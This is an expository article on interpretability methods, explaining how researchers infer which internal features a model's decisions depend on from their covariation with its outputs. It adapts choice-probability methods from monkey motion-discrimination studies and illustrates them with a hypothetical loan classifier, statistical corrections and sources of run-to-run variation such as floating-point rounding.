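# Inferring which internal features an AI model's decisions depend on from covariation with its outputs

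## Features a model contains and features its decisions depend on

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of intermediate numbers. Many of these numbers track recognisable properties of the input, such as the language of a sentence or the count of objects in a picture. Fewer of them matter to any particular decision. To find out which, researchers can change the numbers and watch the output. They can also run the network many times without changing it and check which numbers vary with its choices. Neuroscientists worked out this second method in the 1990s, in experiments on monkeys. People who study AI models can make the same inference, though their setting differs because a network is largely deterministic and they can read or alter every number inside it.

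### A loan classifier

In a network that reads loan applications and answers "approve" or "refuse", each internal unit has a numerical value, its activation, for each application the network processes. A direction, which is a weighted combination of many units, also has an activation. A feature is a unit or direction whose activation tracks some property. One feature might track the applicant's income and another the wealth of the applicant's postcode. The network's last step is to compute a score, or logit, for each possible answer. The logit difference is the logit for "approve" minus the logit for "refuse", and the network approves when it is above zero. This makes the logit difference the decision variable, the continuous quantity that the network compares with a threshold.

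Researchers look for features with probes, which are small separate models, usually linear, trained to predict a property from the activations. If a probe can predict postcode wealth on new applications, the network contains that information. This is unsurprising, because the postcode is in the application and a probe can find the information in any layer that still carries a copy of the input. In *How does the brain compute with probabilities?*, Haefner, Savin and colleagues (2024) make the same point about brains. Information about probabilities is already present at the retina, because one can always calculate the probabilities from there, so a pattern of activity should count as a representation only if the brain uses it.

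Suppose two versions of the classifier compute the logit difference differently. In network A it is 2 × income activation, and in network B it is 2 × income activation + 1 × postcode activation. The multipliers, called readout weights, determine how strongly each feature counts in the decision variable. A postcode probe can work equally well on both networks. For an applicant with an income activation of −0.2 and a postcode activation of 0.6, the logit difference is −0.4 in network A, which refuses the application, and 0.2 in network B, which approves it.

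An intervention, which changes an activation directly, distinguishes the networks. Setting the postcode activation to zero lowers network B's output to −0.4, which changes its decision to a refusal, but leaves network A's output unchanged. A feature is used if changing it, with everything not downstream of it held fixed, would change the decision, so postcode is a used feature only in network B. Setting an activation to zero is one form of ablation, or removal. Experimenters also steer, by adding to an activation, and patch, by replacing it with the activation from another run.

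### Decodable but idle

Trained networks do contain features that look like the postcode in network A. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examined small transformers trained on nested brackets, a task whose relevant structure is fully known. Probes recovered nesting depth and distance well, but ablating the directions they found left behaviour almost unchanged. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a network that solves Sudoku grids, mazes and abstract visual puzzles. Many task variables were decodable, but removing the probe directions had about the same effect as removing random ones, and far less than replacing the network's whole internal state. The comparison with random directions makes this result convincing, because almost any ablation does some damage.

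Language models can also contain features that their outputs don't depend on. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) tested OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, on sequences generated by hidden states. A probe could recover from the model's activations what an ideal observer would believe about those states. Patching had no effect on the output, even when the experimenters replaced the full residual stream, the running state that each layer reads and adds to. The model also did the task poorly, so it is perhaps unsurprising that its output didn't depend on this belief.

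Probes can also miss features that a model's decisions depend on. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. These networks divide an image into pieces and keep a set of activations, called a token, for each one. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens flipped the prediction, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count from those tokens with high accuracy, but patching them no longer affected the prediction. An auditor of the loan classifier therefore cannot tell from a probe's success or failure whether the postcode affects anyone's loan.

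Information can also reach a model's logits without ever changing its answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) distinguishes the final internal state, the logits, and the option with the highest logit. In its example, a model always picks the same class even though its second logit determines the correct class exactly. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) measures a related gap by subtracting the accuracy of a language model's Yes/No answers to causal questions from the accuracy of a linear readout of its hidden state on the same items. A large positive difference means that the right answer was often decodable where the model gave the wrong one.

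### The motion-discrimination experiments

Neuroscientists had faced this problem decades earlier. Cells in the middle temporal visual area (MT) of the monkey brain respond to movement, and each fires most for its own preferred direction. Some of these cells are highly informative about direction, but that does not prove that the monkey relies on them when it judges motion.

*A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons* (Britten, Newsome and colleagues, 1996) compared the responses of single neurons with monkeys' choices. Four macaques watched a patch of flickering dots for two seconds. A fraction of the dots moved together in one of two opposite directions, while the rest appeared at random and masked the movement. The monkey then looked at one of two targets to report the direction. An electrode recorded from a single MT cell during the task. The experimenters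 had matched the position, speed and axis of the motion to that cell's preferences. They recorded 299 cells this way.

To test whether a choice depends on a cell, we need to compare trials with the same stimulus. Strong rightward motion makes a right-preferring cell fire more and also makes the monkey answer "right", so across a mixture of stimuli the cell's firing and the choice would be correlated even if the rest of the brain didn't use the cell's signal. (Network A has the same problem. Wealthy postcodes contain more people with high incomes, so the postcode activation will be correlated with approval across applicants.) Holding the stimulus fixed rules out this explanation. The experimenters therefore used very weak motion, or no motion, so that the monkey gave both answers to the same stimulus, and checked whether the cell had fired more on trials where the monkey chose the cell's preferred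 direction.

Cells fired about 7% more on those trials. Choice probability (CP) measures this effect as the chance that a cell's activity on a random trial ending in one choice exceeds its activity on a random trial ending in the other. A CP of 0.5 means no relation between activity and choice, and the average across cells was about 0.55. Only about a quarter of individual cells had CPs reliably different from 0.5, but 84% of those were above it. A single cell's CP stabilized after roughly 100 trials of each choice.

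Even trials with the same fraction of moving dots normally differ in where each dot falls, so a chance surplus of rightward movement might have driven both the cell and the choice. Britten and colleagues checked this by replaying exactly the same dots on every trial, and the choice probabilities were no smaller. They also moved the dots out of the region of the visual field to which the cell responds, so that the cell no longer carried useful evidence about the task. The positive relation between the cell's activity and the monkey's choice then disappeared, and even reversed slightly. This counts against the idea that general alertness both makes cells more active and changes the monkey's choices.

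### Three readings

The original study favoured a causal interpretation. On this view, the firing of MT cells fluctuates at random and feeds into the decision, so on a close call extra firing pushes the choice towards the cell's preferred direction. The small size of the effect fits a decision that pools many cells, and *A computational analysis of the relationship between neuronal and behavioral responses* (Shadlen, Britten and colleagues, 1996) simulated such pooling. If a CP is a sign that a cell contributes to the decision, a larger CP might also indicate a larger readout weight, though that is a further inference. The original data gave it some support, because cells that were more sensitive to weak motion tended to have higher CPs, but the pattern was clear in only two of the four monkeys.

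The conclusion about MT as a whole rested on electrical stimulation, not covariation. Macke and Nienborg (2019) point out in *Choice (-history) correlations in sensory cortex* that the same group had already shifted the monkeys' choices by stimulating clusters of MT cells. The dispute that followed was about what a cell's covariation with the choice adds.

Sceptics hold that a cell's covariation with the choice adds little about that cell, because it mostly comes from noise shared with other cells, or from feedback. Parker (2013), in *A micro-pool model for decision-related signals in visual cortical areas*, notes that a column-sized piece of cortex may hold 100,000 to 150,000 neurons. If each fluctuated independently, experimenters would almost never find one whose activity visibly predicted the choice. They find such cells regularly, which suggests that large groups fluctuate together and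 that a cell can predict the choice by belonging to the group. Gu, Angelaki and DeAngelis (2014), in *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements*, simulated the extreme case by giving half of 1,000 model neurons a readout weight of zero. These neurons still had choice probabilities different from 0.5 as long as their noise was correlated with that of the neurons in use. Network A would show the same effect if its postcode and income activations rose and fell together.

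Feedback is a separate concern, because the brain state that favours one choice may itself alter the activity of sensory cells. Nienborg and Cumming (2009) argued this in *Decision-related activity in sensory neurons reflects more than a neuron’s causal effect*, using recordings from another visual area, V2. *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* describes the interpretation of choice-related activity as having become less clear over the past decade, which suggests that opinion has moved in their direction.

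A third group of researchers treats the ambiguity as something more information can resolve. *Inferring decoding strategies from choice probabilities in the presence of correlated variability* derives the mathematical relationship between CPs, readout weights and the noise covariance, which is how the cells vary together across trials of the same stimulus. Under the standard model of a decision, in which a weighted sum of activity is compared with a threshold, the weights can be calculated from the CPs and the noise covariance. Gu and colleagues reached a compatible view by simulating cells that respond to self-motion. They found that CPs appear only when noise is correlated, but that the weighting of the cells also seems to shape the pattern.

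This last reading is the most promising for AI models. Neuroscientists record only a small sample of cells, and Macke and Nienborg observe that most of a neuron's inputs probably come from cells they don't record. In an artificial network, a researcher can record all the activations.

### Why use covariation on a model that anyone can alter

If experimenters can set any activation to any value, the obvious approach is to do that instead of relying on statistics. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) make a general case for applying neuroscience methods to AI interpretability, but a method developed to work within the limits of brain recording needs a more specific defence.

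One argument for using covariation is that it requires far fewer runs of the model than ablation. Suppose a network has 10,000 candidate features and a researcher records the activations and output from 1,000 trials, each a single run of the model. Those 1,000 runs are enough to compute a covariation score for every feature, whereas ablating the features one at a time on every trial would take ten million runs. Gradients narrow the difference because one backward pass through the network estimates the effect of a small change in every feature, but the estimate is only good for small changes. Covariation can serve as a first screen, after which the researcher intervenes on the features that pass. Macke and Nienborg recommend this use of correlations and give an example from mice, in which activity in a brain region reflected the animal's previous choices, and the bias from those choices shrank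 when experimenters later silenced the region. Parker similarly calls covariation a weak test but a minimal requirement for taking a set of neurons seriously.

An investigator can also use covariation to study an AI system's past decisions from a log, even when they can't be repeated because the model has been withdrawn or the websites and files it worked with have changed. The log must contain activations as well as text. It must also contain repeated or closely matched inputs, because otherwise differences between inputs will cause both the features and the choices to vary. Few ordinary logs will meet both conditions.

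An intervention may also push the model into a state that no input would produce, so that its response reveals little about its normal operation. Interventions are hard to do well in any case. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites earlier work holding that they should be both complete, removing all of the target property, and selective, leaving unrelated information alone. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes an experiment that steered a language model's activations towards a different answer, with a check fixed in advance to test whether the apparatus worked. The steering changed the answer in none of 400 items, and the paper declares the experiment uninterpretable. It lists unnatural states among several possible explanations that were not tested, so they are a plausible cause of the failure but not a demonstrated one. Covariation avoids the risk of unnatural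 states because it uses only states that the model reaches without intervention.

Inferring dependence from covariation has considerable limitations. Observational data cannot in general settle whether X influences Y or Y influences X, as Macke and Nienborg stress, and an unrecorded common cause can produce the same correlation as either. In an artificial network, the known order of computation rules out some of these possibilities, but features can still vary together for other reasons. Covariation also does not directly show how the decision would have come out if the feature had been different, which is what an auditor would want to know.

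Covariation also depends on which activations happen to vary. The loan classifier will usually produce identical activations when given the same application twice, so the researcher has to introduce variation, for instance by rewording the application without changing the applicant's circumstances. If no rewording changes the postcode activation, postcode will not covary with approval in network B, even though removing it turns an approval into a refusal.

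## How to measure covariation with the input held fixed

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the postcode activation in the loan classifier covaries with approval. The auditor picks one borderline application that the network approves in some wordings and refuses in others. The auditor then runs the network on many wordings, records the postcode activation and the answer each time, and compares the activations in approved runs with those in refused runs.

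The application has to be borderline because, as in the experiments with weak motion, the comparison needs enough runs ending in each decision. In *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys*, the monkeys judged whether images looked like natural textures or like noise, and the experimenters calculated CPs from the images halfway between the two. *Developmental deprivation-induced perceptual and cortical processing deficits in awake-behaving animals* describes a hearing task in which animals reported whether a sound was modulated. They rarely missed strong modulation, so the analysis covered only sounds near the detection threshold. In *Stimulus-dependent relationships between behavioral choice and sensory neural responses*, Chicharro, Panzeri and Haefner (2021) re-analysed the motion-discrimination recordings of Britten and colleagues. They used a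 stimulus strength only if the cell had at least 15 trials at that strength, with at least four ending in each choice.

In a language model, the researcher must also decide at which token to read the activation, since a feature can have a different value at each one. The reading should come from before the model produces its answer, because a later activation may just reflect that answer.

### Choice probability, choice-triggered average and choice correlation

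Suppose a feature's activation is 3, 5 and 6 on the trials that end in choice A, and 2 and 4 on the trials that end in choice B. Pairing each A trial with each B trial gives six pairs. The A trial has the higher activation in five of them (all but 3 against 4), so the CP is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half. The CP equals the area under the ROC curve, a common score for classifiers, for guessing the choice from the activation.

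CP depends only on the order of the activations, so features with very different scales can be compared, and one extreme value can't dominate the result. Neuroscientists usually count a choice as "A" if it matches the cell's preferred stimulus, so they expect values above 0.5. In an AI model it is simpler to call the same answer "A" for every feature. If "A" is approval, a feature that favours refusal will have a CP below 0.5, which is as informative as a CP above 0.5.

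CP can understate the importance of features that are usually inactive. Suppose a feature is zero on 90% of trials, and the model chooses A whenever the feature is active. If the choices split evenly between A and B, the feature is active on 20% of A trials and no B trials. Most pairs of an A trial and a B trial are therefore ties, and the CP is only 0.6, even though the feature perfectly predicts the choice whenever it is active.

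The choice-triggered average is the mean activation on A trials minus the mean activation on B trials. In the five-trial example it is 4.67 − 3, or 1.67. It is in the same units as the activation, so it helps researchers plan an intervention by showing how large a change in the feature normally accompanies a change of answer. Computing it for every unit in a layer also gives a direction from the average B state to the average A state. To compare features on different scales, researchers can divide it by the feature's standard deviation. Chicharro and colleagues show that for weak effects, CP is approximately 0.5 plus 0.28 times this standardised difference. A difference of a tenth of a standard deviation therefore corresponds to a CP of about 0.53.

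Choice correlation is the correlation between a feature's activation and the decision variable, with the input condition held fixed. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* (Yang, Walker and colleagues, 2021) describes it as conceptually simpler and more convenient than CP, with almost identical properties. Experimenters can't observe the decision variable directly when a monkey gives only a left-or-right answer, but they can in the loan classifier, where it is the logit difference.

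For a weak choice correlation, CP is about 0.5 plus 0.45 times the correlation, assuming that choices split evenly and that the activation and the decision variable jointly follow a bell curve. The average CP of 0.55 in the motion experiments thus corresponds to a choice correlation of only about 0.11. The conversion changes somewhat when one answer is more common than the other.

Choice correlation is the best of these measures for one-token answers, because it distinguishes a narrow approval from a comfortable one. It works even when the model gives the same answer on every trial, provided that the logit difference varies. But it assumes that the model compares a continuous decision variable with a threshold, and Chicharro and colleagues point out that CP and the choice-triggered average don't need this assumption. If a model writes several paragraphs before it commits to an answer, there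 may be no single logit difference that serves as the decision variable. CP is safer in that case, and it is the only one of the two that can be computed if a log records the activations and final answer but not the logits.

### What happens when inputs differ

All of these measures can be misleading if the trials mix different inputs. The table below shows eight runs of network A, in which the postcode has no effect on the decision. Applicant 2 has a higher income than applicant 1 and lives in a wealthier postcode. Small changes in wording shift the income activation enough to change some of the answers.

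| Runs | Postcode activation when approved | Postcode activation when refused | CP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant 1 | 0.2 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.50 |
| Applicant 2 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| Both applicants mixed | 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.75 |

Within each applicant's runs, the postcode activation has no relation to the answer. Pooling the applicants' runs produces a CP of 0.75 because applicant 2 has higher postcode activations and more of the approvals. Collecting more runs would only make the auditor more confident of the wrong conclusion.

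A feature may also appear to respond to the input when it actually follows the choice, since choices normally follow the input. In *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons may be misrepresented*, Zaidel, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2017) separated the two contributions in monkeys judging their own motion. Neurons in two brain areas, MSTd and VIP, had superficially similar tuning during the task, but this tuning mainly reflected sensory input in MSTd and choice-related signals in VIP.

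How much of the input to hold fixed depends on the question. Yang and colleagues distinguish variation that remains when the whole stimulus is identical from variation that appears when only the task-relevant part is fixed. In their example, the task is to judge an edge's orientation, and which side of the edge is dark is a nuisance variable. For the loan classifier, the applicant's circumstances are relevant and the wording is a nuisance. If an auditor fixes only the circumstances, the wording can still act as a common cause. For example, if affluent-sounding prose raises both the income and postcode activations, the postcode activation will covary with approval even in network A. Fixing the wording as well would rule this out, but the activations would then need another source of variation.

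### Combining several inputs

A single borderline input may be unrepresentative, so researchers usually want to combine results from several. The most transparent method is to calculate a CP for each input and average them. Inputs with more trials and more evenly split choices should count for more because their estimates are more reliable. Chicharro and colleagues weight each estimate by K × p × (1 − p), where K is the number of trials and p is the choice rate, the fraction of trials on which the model chooses A. An input with 100 trials gets a weight of 25 if the choices split evenly and 9 if they split 90 to 10.

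Another common method is to standardise the activations for each input, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, and then calculate one CP from all the trials together. This removes the spurious relation in the table, but CPs calculated this way are too small, according to the summary in Haefner (2018), *A note on choice and detect probabilities in the presence of choice bias*, of a finding by Kang and Maunsell (2012) in *Potential confounds in estimating trial-to-trial correlations between neuronal response and behavior*.

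Subtracting each input's overall mean before pooling can shrink the difference between A and B trials. Suppose a feature averages one unit higher on A trials than on B trials for either of two inputs. The model chooses A on 90 of 100 trials with input 1 and on 10 of 100 trials with input 2. Most trials with input 1 are A trials, so the overall mean for that input is close to its A mean. After subtraction, its A trials average 0.1 and its B trials −0.9. With input 2, the A trials average 0.9 and the B trials −0.1. When the two inputs are pooled, the A trials average 0.18 and the B trials −0.18, so the difference has shrunk from 1 to 0.36. If the activations also vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1, the CP is 0.76 for each input but about 0.60 after pooling.

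Kang and Maunsell proposed correcting each input's estimated mean and standard deviation for the unequal numbers of A and B trials. In the example, the researcher could subtract the midpoint between the A and B averages instead of the overall mean. The A trials would then average 0.5 and the B trials −0.5 for both inputs, which restores the full gap. The error comes from the calculation alone, and Haefner notes that it is separate from any change in the true CP when choice rates are unequal.

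Regression avoids the problem without a special correction. The researcher fits the equation

activation = baseline for this input + b × choice,

where choice is 1 for A and 0 for B, and each input has its own baseline. The coefficient b is then an average of the choice-triggered averages for the separate inputs. Ordinary least squares weights them by K × p × (1 − p), the same weights as above. It recovers the gap of 1 in the example because it effectively subtracts each input's mean from the choice as well as from the activation. Regression is convenient when there are many inputs with only a few trials each, but an input contributes nothing to b unless the model gave both answers to it.

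If no input occurs more than once, the researcher cannot estimate a separate baseline for each input. The researcher must instead measure properties of the inputs, such as the applicant's income and debts, and include them in the regression. If the researcher omits a relevant property, the regression can show the same spurious relation as the table.

### When one coefficient is not enough

The regression above assumes that activation relates to choice in the same way for every input. Chicharro and colleagues tested this assumption on the recordings from area MT. They predicted each cell's firing from the stimulus and the monkey's choice, using either one choice coefficient for all stimulus strengths or up to three coefficients for different groups of strengths. The extra coefficients are input-by-choice interaction terms, which let the effect of choice vary with the input. The models with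 more than one choice coefficient mostly predicted firing better on trials not used for fitting.

One group of cells appeared to have almost no relation to choice when the statistical model had a single coefficient, because the direction of the relation could differ between stimulus strengths and averaging cancelled it out. The same could happen with a feature in an AI model. If the postcode activation goes with approval for low earners and with refusal for high earners, a single coefficient may be close to zero even though the feature covaries with the answer in both groups.

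Interactions also complicate comparisons between experiments. Chicharro and colleagues warn that a cell's pooled CP may differ between two tasks only because the experimenters used different mixtures of stimulus strengths. Similarly, Britten and colleagues had not tested every cell at the same strengths, so the average CP across cells might change from one strength to another because different cells contributed. To avoid this, the re-analysis grouped the strengths into five ranges and concentrated on the 107 cells, out of 251, that had a usable estimate in every range. Researchers can avoid this problem more easily in an AI model by recording every feature on every input.

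### How many trials a measurement needs

When the true CP is close to 0.5, its standard error is approximately

1 / √(12 × K × p × (1 − p)).

Chicharro and colleagues use this formula to show how unreliable estimates become when one choice is rare. In the MT recordings, the strongest stimuli most often had 30 trials each. If the monkey chose A on 90% of them, only three trials ended in B and the standard error was about 0.18. An estimated CP of 0.6 would then be compatible with no relation. If the same 30 trials were split evenly, the standard error would be about 0.11.

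Halving the error takes four times as many trials. Effects in the brain also vary greatly in size. *Interneuronal correlations at longer time scales predict decision signals* (Wasmuht, Parker and Krug, 2019) reports an average CP of 0.67 when monkeys judged which way an ambiguous cylinder was rotating, compared with 0.56 in earlier experiments with random motion. With evenly split choices, it would take about 100 trials to put a CP of 0.67 three standard errors from chance, about 830 for 0.56, and about 7,500 for 0.52. If the model chose A 90% of the time, a CP of 0.52 would need almost 21,000 trials.

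These numbers help explain why Britten and colleagues found reliable CPs in only about a quarter of cells. With 100 trials of each choice, the standard error is about 0.04, so an average cell, with a CP of 0.55, would be little more than one standard error from chance. Small effects have also been hard to reproduce. *Weak evidence for neural correlates of task-switching in macaque V1* did not find the expected relationship between CP and how sensitive a cell is to the stimulus. It is, by its own account, part of a growing body of work that has not found robust CPs or this relationship. The study was not an exact replication of any earlier one, so it doesn't refute the earlier results.

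Using the logit difference requires fewer trials than sorting trials into two groups by answer, which discards information. A choice correlation of 0.1 takes about 900 trials to reach three standard errors from zero. The corresponding CP, 0.545, takes about 1,500 trials when the choices split evenly, and the gap grows as one answer becomes rarer.

All of these calculations assume independent trials. In animals, a neuron's activity often drifts over time and choices depend on earlier choices. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* warns that such correlations over time can inflate the number of neurons that pass a significance test. But Lueckmann, Macke and Nienborg (2018), in *Can Serial Dependencies in Choices and Neural Activity Explain Choice Probabilities?*, found that removing the effects of history left CPs largely unchanged, even though both the macaques' choices and the activity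 of their V2 neurons showed substantial correlations over time.

Separate runs of an AI model don't affect one another if each starts afresh, but their inputs may still be related. If 1,000 trials consist of 20 paraphrases with 50 trivial variants of each, the effective number of trials may be much closer to 20 than to 1,000. One remedy is to estimate the error by resampling each paraphrase together with its variants, instead of resampling individual trials.

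### Testing thousands of features

A researcher who screens 10,000 features will find some with CPs far from 0.5 by chance. If none of the features were related to the choice, about 455 would still have CPs more than two standard errors from 0.5, and about 27 would be more than three away. With 1,000 trials split evenly between the two choices, the standard error is about 0.018, and the most extreme of 10,000 independent, unrelated features would typically have a CP near 0.57 or 0.43, which is further from 0.5 than the average MT cell's CP.

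The strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false alarm among 10,000 features at 5%, a feature's CP must be at least about 4.6 standard errors from 0.5 to count as significant. With 1,000 trials, that means a CP above about 0.58 or below about 0.42. Detecting a CP of 0.52 would take over 17,000 trials instead of 7,500. Running that many trials would be impractical with a monkey but is often feasible with a model, especially because the same trials can be used for every feature.

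For a first screen, it usually makes more sense to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the features that pass. If 270 features pass a cutoff of three standard errors when chance alone would produce 27, about a tenth of them are probably false. That may be acceptable if the researcher plans to test each one with an intervention, but not if an auditor wants to name a single feature as related to loan refusals.

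Features in a network also tend to vary together, so false positives can come in groups. If a shared fluctuation happens to line up with the choices, hundreds of features may pass at once, and their agreement would add little evidence. A permutation test can account for this. The researcher shuffles the choices among trials of the same input, which leaves the relations between features intact, then recalculates every feature's CP and records the one furthest from 0.5. Repeating this thousands of times shows how far from 0.5 the most extreme CP in the network can fall by chance. If the trials include families of near-identical wordings, the shuffling must keep each family together.

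Even if a feature passes such a test, its CP estimate will probably be too high, because selecting the highest estimates favours those that are high partly by chance. The researcher should therefore measure the selected features again on fresh trials and report the second estimate.

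## Where variation between runs comes from in an AI model

A neural network applies fixed arithmetic to its input, so if the auditor runs the loan classifier 1,000 times on the same application, the postcode activation will be 0.6 and the logit difference 0.2 every time. The correlation between them is undefined, because its formula divides by their standard deviations, which are both zero. A monkey's neurons, by contrast, fluctuate even when the stimulus is identical.

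Language models seem to escape this problem, since they often give different answers to the same prompt. They usually pick each token by a random draw in which tokens with higher logits have higher probabilities. If the loan classifier picked its answer this way, a logit difference of 0.2 would lead to approval on about 55% of runs. The auditor would get roughly 550 approvals and 450 refusals, but every activation would still be the same in all 1,000 runs. Every pair of an approved run and a refused run would be a tie, so every feature would have a CP of exactly 0.5, including the income feature that the decision depends on. The draw comes after the network has computed its activations, so it can't reveal anything about them. (If the activations vary for some other reason, the draw weakens their relation to the answer.)

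Measuring the choice rate doesn't require repeated draws. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, read the choice rates of five language models directly from the probabilities of the first output token. To study covariation, a researcher needs something that changes the activations themselves.

### Rounding differences between batches

The same prompt often produces different text even when a model always picks the token with the highest logit. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) traces the differences to rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding loses the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

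Thinking Machines found that the order of additions in a language model depends on the batch size, the number of requests a server processes together, which changes with how busy the server is. Many people had assumed that the order varies because parallel processors finish at unpredictable times, but a typical run of a language model contains no operation whose result depends on which processor finishes first. When the company asked a large Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, it got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 placed his birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". After the company rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

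Rounding differences are useful for measuring covariation because they can make runs vary even when the input is identical. No detail of the wording can then be a common cause of a feature's activation and the decision, so any correlation between them would have to come from the network's own computation. This makes rounding differences the closest equivalent to the experiment in which Britten and colleagues replayed identical dots.

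Unfortunately, the differences are small. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured them in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changing the batch size typically changed the activations at the end of the prompt by 0.5% to 1.3%, depending on the model. The change was about eight times smaller in float16, which keeps three more binary digits of precision. With 32-bit numbers, almost all the prompt activations in two of the models were identical at every batch size.

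Changes of this size only alter very close decisions. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model on the same text alone and in batches of 32. The model's top-ranked next token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), and at each of those steps the top two logits had been within 0.05 of each other. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compared number formats and found that the internal error was about the same size whether or not the outputs diverged. The diverging and matching cases differed in the gap between the top two logits. A researcher relying on rounding as the source of variation would therefore do better to measure the logit difference, which can shift even when the answer stays the same.

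A harder problem is that rounding produces very few distinct trials. Repeating a run at the same batch size gives the same result, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced identical error statistics, apparently because the software added numbers in the same order for all three. With 512-token texts, batch size had no effect on the gap between the top two logits. The two researchers describe the differences as a small set of arithmetic paths rather than as noise. Changing the hardware adds more paths, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) covered only 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, far fewer than the roughly 900 independent trials needed to detect a choice correlation of 0.1.

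Rounding errors are also correlated between features. Yashwanth (2025) found in *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* that nearly half of the error variance in float16 matrix multiplication came from errors shared between outputs. An unused feature could therefore covary with the decision because its rounding errors resemble those of a used feature, just as an unused neuron can covary with a monkey's choice because it shares noise with the neurons the monkey relies on.

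In most studies, variation from rounding is unwanted. An auditor who re-runs logged prompts to recover missing activations may get slightly different values from the originals, and may get a different decision if the model's options were almost tied. Using 32-bit numbers or a fixed order of additions makes the re-runs agree with one another, but not necessarily with the original run.

### Dropout and random rounding

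Researchers can also make the network itself random. Dropout, a common training technique, sets a random selection of units to zero on each run. Developers normally switch it off after training, but a researcher can leave it on and run the same input many times. The weights stay fixed while the set of zeroed units varies.

Dropout is a form of deliberately injected noise that silences units at random. If the loan classifier approves fewer applications when dropout silences an income unit, the silencing must therefore have caused the drop. An unused unit in the same layer would show no such relation, apart from chance. But silencing units also changes features in later layers, and those features will then covary with one another. Dropout may also put a model into states it never normally reaches, especially if its developers trained it without dropout, as is common for large language models.

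A milder option is random rounding, in which the computer rounds each number up or down by chance, with the nearer value more likely. In *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference* (2026), a study of a small GPT-2 model, ordinary rounding shifted the logits by the same amount on every run, whereas random rounding made them fluctuate. These fluctuations added about one-fiftieth as much to the model's prediction error when the rounding was in an internal layer as when it was in the final step that computes the logits. Random rounding in the final step would be no use for covariation because, like the random draw of a token, it happens after the features are computed.

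### Text the model has already written

A language model that reasons in writing before it answers creates its own variation between runs. Each token it samples becomes part of the input for the next one, so two runs of the same prompt can diverge after a single token. The model then bases its answer on different text in each run.

Reading different tokens changes a model's activations far more than rounding does. Khatri used models that always picked the top token, so their texts diverged only when rounding changed which of several nearly tied tokens ranked first. With bfloat16, changing the batch size gave 25% of inputs different tokens by the twentieth generated token. Khatri then compared probe verdicts at that token between two runs of the same input, across all the changes of batch size and number format in the study. The verdicts differed in 12.9% of cases where the texts had diverged,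 but in only 0.15% of cases where the recorded tokens matched.

A correlation across such runs means that the feature and the decision both vary with the generated text. Suppose a model that explains its loan decisions writes on one run that the applicant has a steady income, and on another that the applicant lives in an expensive area. The second text will probably raise the activation of the postcode feature, whether or not that feature influences the answer. If the researcher fed one run's reasoning back to the model as a fixed input, the activations would stop varying, apart from rounding differences. Generated text is therefore an input that varies outside the researcher's control. It can change the evidence, for example if the model adds up the applicant's debts incorrectly on some runs. It may also state the decision before the final answer, which makes it hard to tell whether a feature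 helped cause the decision or followed it.

### New images with the same strength of evidence

The remaining option is to vary the input deliberately, in ways that shouldn't matter to the task. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test whether a model's logit difference behaves like the decision variable in the standard theory of perceptual decisions. In that theory, the decision variable is the strength of the evidence plus random noise, and its sign determines the choice. A deterministic model has no such noise, so the experimenters showed it many different images with the same strength of evidence and used the variation in irrelevant details as the noise.

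They used three simple visual tasks:

- **Contrast:** The model saw two patches of grainy noise side by side and reported which had the higher contrast. The grain was new in every image, but the experimenters rescaled each patch to give exactly the intended contrast. This avoids the chance surplus of evidence that can occur with random dots.
- **Size:** The model saw two circles, one above the other, and reported which was larger. The experimenters shifted each circle at random by up to six pixels.
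- **Shape:** The model judged whether a shape between a square and a circle was more angular or more round, while its size and position varied slightly.

The main results come from Qwen 2.5 7B. The experimenters repeated the tests on two Gemma models and on Gemini Flash 3, which reasons in writing before it answers.

Stronger evidence produces both larger logit differences and more correct answers, so the two would be related even if the irrelevant details had no effect. To allow for this, Kumaran and colleagues sorted the images into four bins by strength of evidence and fitted the equation

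log-odds of a correct answer = baseline for this bin + β × size of the logit difference.

For Qwen on the contrast task, β was 4.12 (z = 53.42), so each additional unit of logit difference multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 60. The relation was also clear in the size task (z = 32.29) and the shape task (z = 19.47). Gemma 3's coefficient on the contrast task was much smaller, at 0.55, but its logit differences covered a wider range and its z-score was almost the same, at 52.11.

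Strength still varied somewhat within each bin, which could explain part of this relation but is unlikely to explain all of it. In a separate analysis of the contrast task, strength alone predicted correctness with an area under the ROC curve of 0.864, and adding the logit difference raised this to 0.926.

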